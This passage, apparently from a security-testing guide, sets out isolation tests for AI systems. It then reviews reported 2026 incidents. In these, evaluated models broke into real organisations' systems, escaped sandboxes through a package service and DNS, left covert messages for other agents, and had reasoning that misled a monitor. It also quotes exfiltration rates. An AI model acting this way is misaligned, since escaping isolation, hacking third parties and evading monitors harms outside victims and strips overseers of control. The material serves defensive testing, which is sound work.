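| Forbidden connections | From each component, attempt every connection that the map doesn't permit | Every attempt fails and leaves a record; permitted connections still work |
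| Marked data | Put a random string in one test tenant's prompts and files; look for it from another test tenant, and in logs and backups | No copy outside the approved stores |
| Exfiltration drill | Try to send 1 GB of dummy data out of the weight enclave by every exit | The system blocks the data or holds it to the output limit; an alarm sounds within 10 minutes; staff stop it within 30 |
| Revoked credentials | Cancel a test API key, session token, certificate and staff account, then try to use them | The system refuses each within one minute and cuts off open streams |
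| Failed controls | Turn off each control in turn and force a failover | The service follows its failure rules and still passes the forbidden-connection test |
| Reconstruction | One team stages an incident; another has only the logs | The second team identifies who acted, what they did and every affected tenant within four hours |

With 12 kinds of component, there are 132 possible one-way connections. If the map permits 20, a script has to confirm that the other 112 fail. A connection can also fail because nothing is listening at the far end, so the test could pass even though the route is open. To prevent this, the testers should start a temporary listener there before each attempt. The four zones in Guo and Tomlinson's draft give a rough first list of 12 one-way connections between zones. The draft allows the storage zone to exchange data with outside systems, so the test has to cover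 that exit as well as the gateway.

Like a random check of the logs, the marked-data test needs about 3,000 attempts to rule out a 0.1% leak rate with 95% confidence, and the attempts have to resemble real traffic. Leaks through the cache need a separate timing test. Marked data is also useful outside a formal test. After the phishing drill in which Claude Code sent out an employee's credentials, Anthropic's staff shared the prompt that had worked on the company's internal Slack. Some of the company's AI agents read Slack, so the staff added a marker to the discussion to reveal whether any agent had picked it up.

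An exfiltration drill at the example's limit of 2 Mbit/s would send out 150 MB in ten minutes, or 0.015% of the size of the weights. The testers should repeat the drill at a tenth of that speed. If no alarm sounds all day, they know that a thief could take 2.2 GB a day unnoticed. The drill should run the transfer directly rather than ask a model to do it, because a well-behaved model might refuse, and the testers would not find out that the network allowed the transfer.

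To test reconstruction, the first team can also delete one component's log beforehand. The second team should notice the gap and fill it from other records.

### Test environments that were connected to the internet

Several AI companies discovered in 2026 that their models had reached real outside systems during security tests. The test environments did not serve customers, but they depended on the same kind of boundary as a code sandbox or a weight enclave.

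The largest group of cases came from exercises built by Irregular, a company that measures models' hacking skills. The model had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of the report, and neither had detected the intrusion.

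In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In July it had said that the models believed the real systems were part of the simulation. It now concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, but it still thought that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

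Meta and Google had similar cases. Meta said in a statement that its model exploited a flaw in another company's service after a misconfiguration by Irregular (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff chose a name for one fictional company without noticing that it matched a real web domain.

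The forbidden-connection test would have found this fault, because a single attempt to reach a harmless outside address before each run would have shown that the environment was connected. Reading transcripts was a much less efficient way to find it. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that the logs were already full of legitimate attacks. Anthropic's first review found six affected runs out of 141,006. Someone reading transcripts at random would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

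Automated monitors can miss such cases too. When Anthropic ran its newer offline monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. That reasoning doesn't change what a record of network traffic contains, so the record is better evidence here than the model's account.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Partners should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. Some exercises require the internet, so both companies need to agree in writing on which connections should exist. Without that agreement, the test has no pass criterion.

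The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Incident Report* that some of its test agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Checking for an open connection wouldn't have helped, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Its security team detected the problem on July 28 from unusual data transfers leaving its systems. An exfiltration drill tests whether such transfers set off an alarm.

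At OpenAI, the boundary failed less obviously, through a service that models were allowed to reach. In its first account, OpenAI described the environment as highly isolated, with one permitted path to an internal service that supplied software packages, but that service was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models exploited unknown flaws in the service to get online, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

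OpenAI had tested this sandbox beforehand, but a test of direct connections might well have passed. To find the route through the package service, the testers would have had to assume that an attacker controlled the service, then try to reach the internet from there. Agents that were supposed to work separately also left each other messages in the package service. Testers could have exposed this weakness by planting a marked string there from one sandbox and trying to read it from another.

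The recovery also went wrong. One OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who responded when the package service failed in July didn't understand how serious the problem was. They rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations, and by July 8 the agents had found another way out. It can be safe to roll back a system before diagnosing the failure, but not to restart the same workload. After an intrusion, the example provider should reconnect nothing until a boundary test has passed. OpenAI has since begun investing in automated, continuous tests of its isolation.

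In another OpenAI case, on September 20, an agent in a training environment used DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses, to get around the network restrictions and reach a public chatbot, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access. It also found other cases in which it had treated an attempt as a failure because the agent didn't get the information it was looking for, even though requests had left the environment. A forbidden-connection test should therefore include DNS lookups and fail if any request gets out, whether or not an answer comes back.

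Monitoring detected the September incident after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued until about two and a half hours had passed. In August, OpenAI had said that staff who receive one of its most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. An exfiltration drill should time the whole response, including how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the run.
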